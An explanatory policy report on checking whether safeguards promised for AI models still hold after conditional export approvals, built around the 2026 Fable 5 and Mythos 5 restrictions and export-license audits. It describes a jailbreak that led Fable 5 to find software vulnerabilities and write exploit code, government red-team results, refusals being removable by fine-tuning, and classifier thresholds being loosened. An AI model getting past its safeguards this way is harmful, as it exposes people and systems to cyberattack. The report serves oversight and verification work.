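# Verifying That Promised AI Safeguards Hold After a Conditional Release Approval

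## What a conditional approval promises and what must be checked afterwards

In a conditional approval, a government allows the release of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or lifts a restriction on one, in return for safeguards that the developer promises to keep in place. The developer might promise to maintain a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, or to let only listed organizations use the model. The US Commerce Department made decisions of this kind in June 2026, when it restricted and then cleared two models developed by Anthropic. Three months after such an approval, the filter may be looser or the model may be different, so a regulator who relied on the promise needs a way to check whether it still holds.

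Export licensing is a sensible starting point because Commerce used export control law to restrict the Anthropic models, and licensing officials already have a routine for attaching conditions to licenses and later checking whether they were met.

### How an export license works

A US company that wants to sell a controlled item abroad applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The application lists the importer who takes delivery, the end user who will operate the item, and the intended use, according to *Export Controls* (2004), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The importer and the end user may be different firms. For example, an Indian company might import thermal cameras and sell them to other companies in India.

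BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the Export Administration Regulations on license applications, sets the timetable. BIS has nine days to ask for missing information and either decide the case or refer it to other departments. Defense, Energy and State may review any application, and each has 30 days after a referral to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If a department doesn't respond in time, BIS assumes it has no objection. When departments disagree, the case goes up through a series of committees, and BIS must resolve it or send it to the President within 90 days. The clock can stop while BIS negotiates conditions with the applicant, or while officials do a pre-license check to establish who the recipient is and whether it is reliable.

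Conditions allow some sales that a department would otherwise block. At the time of its review, GAO counted 54 standard conditions, covering how a buyer may use an item and who may have access to it. One barred any wide-area network connection without specific US government authorization, presumably because people could use a networked computer from elsewhere. Officials also wrote conditions for particular sales. For example, a license for chipmaking equipment might set a minimum size for the circuit features the buyer could produce with it.

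Once BIS issues the license, the exporter may ship. The license covers only the item, end use and parties described in the application, and it generally lasts four years. The exporter must send the conditions in writing to everyone they bind. Shipping a different item requires a replacement license. If the exporter hid a material fact when applying, the license is treated as void from the day it was issued. BIS can also revoke any license without notice.

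The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) follows up on only a small share of licenses with an end-use check, which is a check on a foreign recipient of controlled goods. BIS calls a check made after delivery a post-shipment verification. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce agency, lists monitoring of license conditions among the purposes of these checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes five steps. First, a specialist uses shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports to pick a shipment. Second, officials arrange the visit with the US embassy and the foreign government. Third, an export control officer or agent visits the site and collects evidence. Fourth, the specialist records the result, and a supervisor decides whether to rate it favorable, unfavorable,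 or, if the check could not be completed, unverified. Fifth, after a bad or incomplete result, the specialist puts the parties on a watch list and begins follow-up action.

Under the guidelines GAO describes, an officer on site must check whether the goods are at the facility, whether the whole shipment is accounted for, and whether the buyer uses the equipment as the license states. The officer also looks for signs of impropriety and notes evasive answers. A serial number that does not match the manufacturer's record is enough to leave a check inconclusive.

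An inspector can check the network condition by looking at the computer, its cables and its settings. Checking the chip condition takes an engineer, who has to judge from the tool and its output what the buyer is making. But in both cases the item is a machine that sits in a room, has a serial number, and will probably be much the same next month.

### What changes when the item is an AI model

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers stored as computer files. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). An inspector can notice that a diverted machine tool is missing from the factory floor, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so accounting for "the whole shipment" shows very little about whether anyone has diverted a copy. The licensing rules already partly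 reflect this difference, since under Part 750 BIS sets a quantity limit for goods but none for software or technology.

A hosted model stays on computers that the developer chooses, and users reach it over the internet without ever holding it. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a user of Fable 5, one of the two Anthropic models, sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. An officer who visited the end user, as in a normal post-shipment verification, would find someone using a web browser, while most of the evidence would be with the developer.

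The developer can also change a hosted model overnight without shipping anything, and customers may not notice. Many such changes are well meant. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes a new filter that it trained in under three weeks to answer the government's concerns, and says it will keep refining the filter because it blocks too many harmless requests. A regulator who tested the filter on the day of approval would soon have results for an older version. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) argues that export controls fit hosted models poorly because lawmakers designed them around separate transfers of an identifiable item, while a hosted model is a service that people can use at any time.

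### Deemed exports and the "is informed" letter

A deemed export takes place inside the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a company shows controlled design documents to an engineer from India in a Texas office, it has exported them to India. The rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents or naturalized citizens.

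How much an inspector must check depends on what counts as a release. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* covers inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, as well as spoken or written exchanges of it. A foreign employee who works directly with a model's weights fits that description fairly well, but a customer who types questions into a hosted model fits it badly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites three BIS advisory opinions under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Commerce took a broader view of Anthropic's models and treated access itself as the export. An inspector needs to know who can reach certain files if the control covers weights, but needs to know about every account if it covers access.

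BIS uses an "is informed" letter to tell an individual company that it needs a license for specific transactions. Each letter specifies the items or activities it covers, the policy for judging applications, and how to apply (BIS, 2024). A company that ignores the letter faces the same penalties as one that breaks any other license requirement. BIS can send a letter without first inviting public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the agency does not need formal agreement from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy either (S&P Global, 2026).

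That speed makes the approval harder to verify later. The ordinary route produces an application describing the item, the end use and the parties, which an inspector can compare with the facts. If Commerce restricts a model by one letter and clears it by another, there may be no such application. The clearing letter would then have to describe the model and its safeguards in enough detail for someone to check them.

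### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Developers put safeguards in a model's weights, by training it to behave in a certain way, and in the systems through which users reach it. Anthropic describes both kinds for Fable 5. The company trained the model to decline dangerous requests. It also runs safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers they rate as dangerous, and analyzes usage records afterwards for patterns of misuse.

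Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show why the location of a safeguard matters for verification. Anthropic built both products on the same underlying model, releasing Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners with fewer. An inspector who confirmed only which underlying model was running could not tell which product a customer was getting.

A safeguard's location also determines what happens to it if the weights leave the developer's computers, either through theft or because the developer releases an open-weight model that anyone can download. Trained refusals are copied with the weights, but the new holder can remove them by fine-tuning, or training the model further on a smaller set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models for this reason. Safeguards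 around the model are not copied with the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do that a publisher of weights cannot: monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model.

| Safeguard | Where it is | Does it go with a copy of the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material left out of the training data | Inside the model | Yes, though the holder can train the model on such material |
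| Trained refusals | Inside the model | Yes, though the holder can remove them by fine-tuning |
| Safety classifier | Around the model | No; the holder could add one but has no need to |
| Account and identity checks | Around the model | No |
| Monitoring and usage limits | Around the model | No |
| Power to cut off a user or withdraw the model | Around the model | No |

Developers have partial remedies after they publish a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions watermarks in the model's output and fingerprints that let investigators trace an altered model back to its source, but acknowledges that both are harder to sustain once the weights are public. A surviving fingerprint only helps identify a copy that someone has already found. An approval that relies on a classifier or account checks therefore applies, in practice, only to a hosted model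 whose weights remain private.

### The four checks

A regulator who returns to an approved model has four things to confirm:

- Identity: is this the model that the government approved?
- Configuration: are the promised safeguards switched on?
- Effectiveness: do the safeguards still work?
- Recipients: do only approved users have access?

Export officers will recognize most of this list. They can confirm identity from a serial number, configuration from an unplugged network cable, and recipients from the name on the factory gate. The parallel is weaker for effectiveness, because an unplugged cable keeps working without attention, while an unchanged classifier can fail next month if somebody finds a new jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

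In an invented example, a regulator lets a developer called Larkfield release Heron, a model it hosts, on three conditions. All requests from the public must pass through a safety classifier that blocks at least 95 percent of a set of cyberattack requests. Larkfield may provide a version without the classifier only to 40 named organizations that defend power grids and hospitals. Larkfield may not retrain or replace Heron without new approval.

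The classifier condition requires checking both how the classifier is configured and how well it works. To confirm that it is on, the regulator would need to examine every route by which the public reaches Heron, including Larkfield's own website, the interface for software developers and any cloud companies that resell access. For each route, it would want the current settings and a sample of logs with the classifier's verdicts. Because Larkfield prepares the logs, the regulator should also send unannounced test requests from ordinary accounts. A blocked request is good evidence that the classifier was on for that account and route at that moment.

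Confirming that the classifier still works takes a larger test. The regulator needs the results from the day of approval for comparison, and new prompts, because Larkfield may have tuned the classifier on the old ones. Suppose the classifier blocks 188 of 200 new prompts. That is 94 percent, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the regulator cannot tell whether the rate has fallen below the promised 95 percent. With 2,000 prompts, the margin shrinks to about one point. Real attackers look for the one prompt that works instead of sending a random sample, so the regulator would also need skilled testers who do the same. It should also ask to see each change to the classifier's threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks a request. Larkfield has a legitimate commercial reason to raise the threshold a little whenever customers complain, and after enough small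 changes the classifier could still be on everywhere but block much less than it did at approval.

Enforcing the ban on retraining requires a way to check that Heron is still the approved model. At approval, the regulator could record a cryptographic hash of Heron's weights, a short string computed from the files that changes if anyone alters even one number. Months later it could compute the hash again. A match would show that the approved files still exist on Larkfield's computers, but the regulator would also need evidence from the running servers to learn whether those files produce the answers that customers receive. It would also need to decide in advance what counts as a change. Part 750 lists minor changes that need no replacement license, such as a lower price or a buyer's new address in the same country. Heron's approval would need a similar list, which might let Larkfield adjust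 the instructions it gives the model before each conversation but still forbid any further training.

For the condition limiting access to 40 organizations, the regulator has to check who is using the model. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes a real letter with a similar condition, which in June 2026 cleared Mythos 5 for entities named in an annex and their foreign employees. The regulator would compare Larkfield's list of accounts with the 40 names, then check how Larkfield established who was behind each account, and look at logs that might reveal a shared password or a contractor's staff using a hospital's access. The condition also has to depend on something that Larkfield can observe. Anthropic switched off both of its models for everyone in June 2026 because it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real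 time, and a regulator reading the same account records would have been no better able to verify it.

The recipients check has to cover who may have taken the model's weights, as well as who has access to the running model. To check the weights, the regulator would need records of who opened or copied the files, and some assurance that Larkfield's systems record every route to them. Even complete records would cover only copies made through those routes.

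## The 2026 approvals of Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. After an order from the Commerce Department, it had switched both off by the night of June 12, and both were back in use on July 1. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, this was the first time the US government had ordered a company to restrict access to one of its AI models. Officials later withdrew the order in return for promises, which the public knows about mostly from leaked letters and Anthropic's own posts.

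### From launch to shutdown

Since April, Anthropic had kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at finding exploitable flaws in software. Only members of Project Glasswing, the company's program for organizations that defend important software, could use it. With Fable 5, Anthropic tried to sell a model of that class to everyone while preventing users from accessing its most dangerous skills. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

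Researchers at Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to say that the models could be jailbroken, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. When that failed, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios.

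The formal order was an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, dated June 12. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The stated worry was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The order didn't prohibit Americans from using them, but Anthropic cut off their access too because it couldn't check users' nationality.

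### The clearances of June 26 and June 30

Lutnick's second letter, on June 26, cleared Mythos 5 for the organizations listed in its annex and let Anthropic's foreign employees use the model again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 institutions were cleared, including large companies and government agencies. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month. The government's list was therefore probably shorter than Anthropic's.

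Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also quotes him reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

The government first cleared Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, probably because officials could decide who would use it, while anyone with an account could use Fable 5. Any clearance of Fable 5 would therefore have to depend on its safeguards, whereas the Mythos clearance depended mainly on the recipients. Fable 5 stayed offline while Anthropic trained a new classifier to block what the Amazon researchers had found.

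On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which he cited a BIS evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models and said that neither needed a license. The annex's limits on who could use Mythos 5 had therefore lasted only four days. Anthropic still restricts Mythos 5 to selected organizations and says it is coordinating with the government on adding more, but after June 30 an inspector would no longer have a license condition to check recipients against.

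### What Anthropic promised

Reuters saw the June 30 letter. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments from it:

- Anthropic will proactively detect and address security risks.
- It will cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It will report any malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. (How much legal force these letters have is a separate question, for the section on laws and agreements.)

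Anthropic's own post of the same day has four commitments, and they are more detailed:

- Government testers will get early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards for those models. Anthropic staff will work with them during testing.
- When someone finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, Anthropic will quickly investigate it and notify the government. It will share the new safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them, and will show officials its reports on threats before publishing them.
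- Anthropic will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers toward a voluntary industry standard.

Both lists include cooperation and reporting, but the letter covers "any" malicious activity, at least in Sobhan's summary, while Anthropic's post refers to significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns. A company with millions of users presumably sees small-scale malicious activity every day, so the wording could determine whether it must send the government a few reports a year or a constant stream.

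The two documents also treat future models differently. *Fable is Back*, by the commentator Alberto, quotes the letter as covering "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". Anthropic offers early access only for models that advance the frontier, and doesn't say that the government will help decide when to release them. A regulator relying on the letter might expect to be consulted about a modest update, which Anthropic's post would not require. The research teams, computing power and industry standard appear only in the post, so it is unclear whether Commerce could treat a failure to provide them as a breach.

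Neither Sobhan's summary nor the passages Alberto quotes mention the new classifier, which addressed the government's complaint. Anthropic describes the classifier as work already done and says the company will keep adjusting it. As far as these accounts show, Anthropic has not promised to keep it at any particular strength.

### Which promises an outsider could test

The table sorts the commitments by the four checks: identity, configuration, effectiveness and recipients. An outsider here means someone with an ordinary account and no access to Anthropic's records.

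| Promise | Check it bears on | Could an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks (letter) | Effectiveness | In part. Anyone can see whether a known jailbreak still works, but the promise has no deadline or pass mark |
| Cooperate on protocols, standards and releases (letter) | None directly | No. Only the two parties know what they have discussed |
| Report malicious activity (letter) | Recipients, since it concerns what users do with their access | No. Only Anthropic's usage records could reveal a missing report |
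| Give government testers early access (post) | Identity and effectiveness, because early tests provide a baseline | No, unless the testers publish |
| Share information on jailbreaks and new safeguards (post) | Effectiveness | In part. A researcher who reports a jailbreak can see whether it stops working, but can't see what Anthropic told the government |
| Provide staff and computing power for joint research (post) | None directly | No, apart from any research that the partners publish |
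| Work toward an industry standard (post) | None directly | In part. A published standard would be visible, but Anthropic's share of the work might not be |

None of the promises directly covers configuration, so Anthropic could raise its classifier's threshold without clearly breaking any of them. The promises cover identity only slightly better. Early testing would give officials a baseline for a new model, but no promise in either list bars Anthropic from retraining the model afterwards.

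Outsiders can still learn something about configuration, because Fable 5 tells users when Opus 4.8 has answered in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted these substitutions before launch and found them on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its main set of tests. Most of those tasks were science questions, so the figure is weak evidence about hacking requests. But the method is cheap, and an inspector could repeat it every month with a fixed set of cybersecurity requests. It works only while Anthropic keeps showing the notice. According to the Center for AI Safety, the company originally planned to hide substitutions on requests related to AI development, but reversed that after AI researchers and developers complained.

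In a post published after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic gave a more useful standard for testing by describing how the classifiers should treat four groups of cybersecurity requests. They should block all prohibited requests, such as those to write ransomware, and also block high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. Many low-risk requests should go through, though the classifiers still block a large fraction as a precaution. They are not supposed to block routine defensive work such as debugging.

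An outside tester could write requests for each group and compare the results with this description. Results for the prohibited group would be the easiest to interpret, since any answer from Fable 5 would be a failure. For the low-risk group, Anthropic could have intended either outcome. Anthropic warns that the classifiers may change, and its later Fable 5.1 allows some vulnerability discovery, so a tester would need to keep a dated copy of the description with the results.

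### The evidence behind the approval

Anthropic's main evidence is that the new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases. The company trained the classifier to target the behavior described in that report, so a competent repair should score high. The result is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem, but weak evidence about other jailbreaks.

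Even for this one technique, the figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic's post doesn't state the number of attempts or how much the testers varied the wording. If they made 300 independent attempts and the classifier stopped all of them, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true block rate was at least 99 percent. A few dozen attempts would be too few to support that claim, even if the classifier stopped every one.

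The rate also applies to single attempts, while an attacker can try repeatedly. At a rate of exactly 99 percent, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic responds that in the rare failures, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This claim matters as much as the percentage and could well be true, but the company provides no examples or scores to support it.

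There is more evidence about the safeguards Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic paid outside researchers to find flaws in them, and in over 1,000 hours of testing the researchers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behavior. An unnamed outside partner sent the model harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them.

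The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got further when it tested the final launch version. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that worked on single requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to SC Media. After about two days it had extended the method to malicious tasks with several steps, though it never completed a long one. The institute cautioned that it was working in a compressed period with methods it had to adapt, so the time it took is not a fair measure of the safeguards' strength.

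These results are reasonably consistent. Fable 5's safeguards stopped people who relied on published tricks, but government experts found a partial way through in days. These tests all came before the new classifier, and the only reported government tests of that classifier are by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Anthropic writes that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

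CAISI appears to have published nothing on these tests. In the week Fable 5 launched, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that report and says CAISI was expected to keep testing internally. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House on June 30, the day Commerce lifted the controls, asking it to let CAISI publish its research again. His office reproduced the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). CAISI, by then renamed, still wasn't publishing in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

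Anthropic probably reported CAISI's opinion accurately, because CAISI belongs to the department that was deciding the case and officials could easily have contradicted a false account. But the opinion is little help in checking the safeguards later. "Extraordinarily strong" might mean that CAISI's best testers failed to break them after weeks of work, or that they did better than other companies' safeguards. A later inspector would need to know CAISI's prompts, its success rates and which version it tested.

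Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of diversion risks in both clearances, but the passages quoted by reporters give no results. Fox Business noted at the time that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. In August, the administration finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It had not released the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not use it to work out what standard Fable 5 would have to meet.

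### How serious the jailbreak was

The administration and Anthropic disagree about the danger and what happened before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said on the day of the order that officials had not identified specific concerns (Fortune, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* describes the government's fear that the models' hacking skills would reach "people who shouldn't have them".

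Much of the official criticism was about how Anthropic responded to the warning. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, cites a senior official who blamed the export controls on that response. Other officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to take the matter seriously. That may explain why the first promise in the June 30 letter is about actively detecting and fixing problems and has no technical target.

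Anthropic argues that the jailbreak revealed nothing dangerous. It tested weaker models on the same vulnerabilities and says that many, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. It says every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If so, attackers gained nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't already get elsewhere. The company also objects that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that the government would stop nearly all new releases if it applied the same standard to everyone.

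Some specialists thought the order did more harm than the jailbreak. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, who organized the letter and once headed security at Facebook, said the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive research.

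Anthropic's comparison is a good answer to the claim that this particular output was dangerous. But the company chose the models and ran the tests, and the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show what the same technique would have produced on a harder target. The Center for AI Safety makes the government's case better than officials did. It argues that because Anthropic itself had decided a model with these abilities was too dangerous to release without safeguards, an easy way around those safeguards could be a serious risk even if the first person to find it did nothing harmful.

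The disagreement therefore depends largely on how far the technique generalizes. Testers could check this by using it on Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 found them, the government was right to be alarmed, but if the classifiers stopped it, Anthropic was right to call this a borderline case. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but doesn't describe such a test.

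### A scale for jailbreak severity

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that developers and governments need an agreed way to judge jailbreaks. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker AI models.
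- Breadth: how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works for.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores places the jailbreak on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, though assessors could presumably still raise it.

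By Anthropic's account, the capability gain from the Amazon jailbreak was zero because weaker models could do the same things. An official who believed the technique would work on harder targets would start with a higher score. The scale would have made it easier to see where the two sides differed, but they would still have needed to agree on which tests to run and who would run them.

A regulator should also be careful about writing this scale into a condition, because a jailbreak's score depends on what other tools can do at the time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the Log4Shell software vulnerability in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could, would have scored as severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. That makes sense for deciding what to fix first. But if an approval required a developer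 to prevent all jailbreaks above CJS-2, the condition would become weaker as other models improved, even if its wording stayed the same.

Anthropic also promises that for jailbreaks rated most severe on the scale, such as one that criminals are using to devastate power grids or banks, it will begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Officials could check whether it responds this promptly by comparing the times of the report, the confirmation and the first fix. They would probably also want a time limit for the confirmation, since Anthropic could otherwise delay the fix by taking longer to assess the severity.

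### GPT-5.6 and the list of approved customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Commerce cleared Mythos 5 for selected users. It came in three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, at the government's request, the company began with a small group of customers whom officials had cleared. OpenAI described the procedure as sharing names with the government and receiving feedback. It expected to add customers the following week and hoped to make all three models generally available within weeks.

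OpenAI also said that in higher-risk cases, a larger model reviews the conversation and can withhold an answer. The company had spent 700,000 hours of processor time attacking its own system to find weaknesses, and planned two more weeks of testing by people before the wider launch. The processor hours indicate how much effort went into the search, but an inspector would also need to know what weaknesses OpenAI found and whether it fixed them. OpenAI reported that Sol did not reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one.

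For a regulator, the main difference from the Anthropic case is that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. Anthropic had letters that named models, recipients and commitments, but the published description of OpenAI's arrangement includes nothing equivalent. An inspector would have to ask officials and the company what they had agreed. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, called the emerging system an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default.

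The list of approved customers could also be useful only during the preview, when an inspector could have compared it with OpenAI's accounts, much as one could have compared the annex with Anthropic's. General release would make the list irrelevant and leave the model's safeguards as the main protection, just when many more people could try to get around them. A regulator planning to check those safeguards would benefit from collecting its baseline results during the preview.

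### How far this case can be generalized

The Anthropic case shows that a government can restrict two models and clear them again within 18 days, largely on the basis of tests that the public hasn't seen. It also provides real promises to examine, which is more useful than guessing what a developer might agree to. The record is unusually full because officials and company sources talked to reporters, and several news organizations saw the letters. Outsiders might learn much less about an agreement made quietly.

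A regulator can't judge from one case how often developers keep promises like these. Almost all the public evidence is about the weeks before approval, when Anthropic had a strong incentive to cooperate because its best models were offline. To learn what tends to happen months later, when that pressure has gone, a regulator needs to study many approvals that inspectors went back to check, and export licensing provides these.

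## Audits of export license conditions and post-shipment checks

GAO and the Commerce Department's inspector general have repeatedly examined whether Commerce follows up on the exports it controls. Their audits, published between 1999 and 2026, cover thousands of checks on physical goods and none on AI safeguards, but they record how officials handled license conditions over several years and under different administrations.

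### What officials checked on site

GAO's 2004 audit is the most informative because its staff visited companies that Commerce had inspected. It covered fiscal years 2000 to 2002 and 14 "countries of concern", which GAO picked because they appeared on at least five of 12 US government lists. GAO read the reports on 428 post-shipment verifications in eight of these countries and surveyed agents who had made such checks. Its staff also watched a team at work in Russia and spoke to 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia.

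Commerce approved 7,680 licenses for countries of concern in those three years and attached conditions to 99 percent of them. The 428 checks equal about 6 percent of the number of licenses approved, but the share of licenses checked was somewhat lower because some checks were on goods that had not needed a license.

Officials rated 82 percent of the checks favorable. Under Commerce's guidance at the time, a favorable rating meant that the item was at the location on the license and that officials had found no discrepancy between its stated and actual use. It did not mean that officials had checked the license conditions. A computer in the right building, used for the right company's accounts, could be rated favorable even if it was connected to a network that the conditions prohibited.

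Agents gave 62 favorable ratings, more than one in six of the total favorable ratings, without seeing the item. Sometimes the buyer had built the item into another product or used it up, and sometimes it was portable. In January 2003, for example, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal imaging cameras to demonstrate to customers. All but one of the cameras were out in the field, so the agents took the company's word that it was following the conditions and rated the check favorable.

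Agents also made 104 of the 428 checks at the importer's office when they should have visited the end user. They rated 57 of these checks favorable.

The company interviews suggest that license conditions received little attention even when agents reached the right address. Nine of the 25 companies told GAO that US officials had not asked about the conditions or tried to verify them. Only five of the 25 had a copy of the conditions, and another 13 said they knew about them but had nothing in writing. When GAO asked one Indian company for its license conditions, the company produced the sales contract because it thought "conditions" meant the terms of the purchase.

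GAO did not present the 25 companies as a random sample. Even in a random sample this small, nine out of 25 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 18 to 57 percent. The interviews are good evidence that agents skipped conditions fairly often, but not of the exact rate.

Lack of training was part of the problem. GAO surveyed 35 agents, and 26 replied. Over three-fourths of the 26 said they had no training in electronics, telecommunications, information security and several other fields that together accounted for 89 percent of the checks. About two-thirds found it easy to assess conditions on digital computers and machine tools. But about three-fourths said the task was difficult, or equally difficult and easy, for information systems (including software), toxic chemicals and biological pathogens.

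One check in the audit shows what competent verification required. In February 2003, Commerce assembled a team of Commerce and Defense Department engineers to inspect chipmaking tools in China. The engineers spent a day learning about the tools and how to tell whether the buyer was complying, then examined the equipment and concluded that the buyer was. This was a much better basis for a favorable rating than a conversation at an importer's office, but Commerce could hardly have assembled such a team 428 times.

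Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations but disputed its conclusion that post-shipment checks gave only limited assurance. It argued that GAO had exaggerated the checks' role in enforcing conditions and undervalued the information they provided for later licensing decisions. GAO replied that Commerce's own guidance described the checks as the first line of defense against illegal transfers after export, and that Commerce officials had ranked them below industry tips and other agencies' information when deciding on licenses. GAO's argument is stronger, because if the checks were never meant to test conditions, Commerce had no routine way of testing them.

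GAO later recorded that Commerce had made the recommended changes by June 2006. Commerce revised its agents' manual, checklist and training. Agents had to bring the license conditions to each visit and report whether the company was complying. A visit no longer counted as successful if the agent could not check compliance. Commerce also began requiring exporters to give end users the conditions in writing.

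These were sensible fixes, but GAO recorded changes to rules and forms, not whether agents then behaved differently. The definition of a favorable rating has become stricter. In its May 2026 audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General defines it as full compliance with the license terms and US export regulations. But of the 157 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that auditors reviewed, 111 lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence in the official system. For seven of those, specialists could find no documents anywhere, not even the summary of the visit. Supervisors based the final ratings mostly on that summary, and sometimes never received the photographs and emails that officers had collected.

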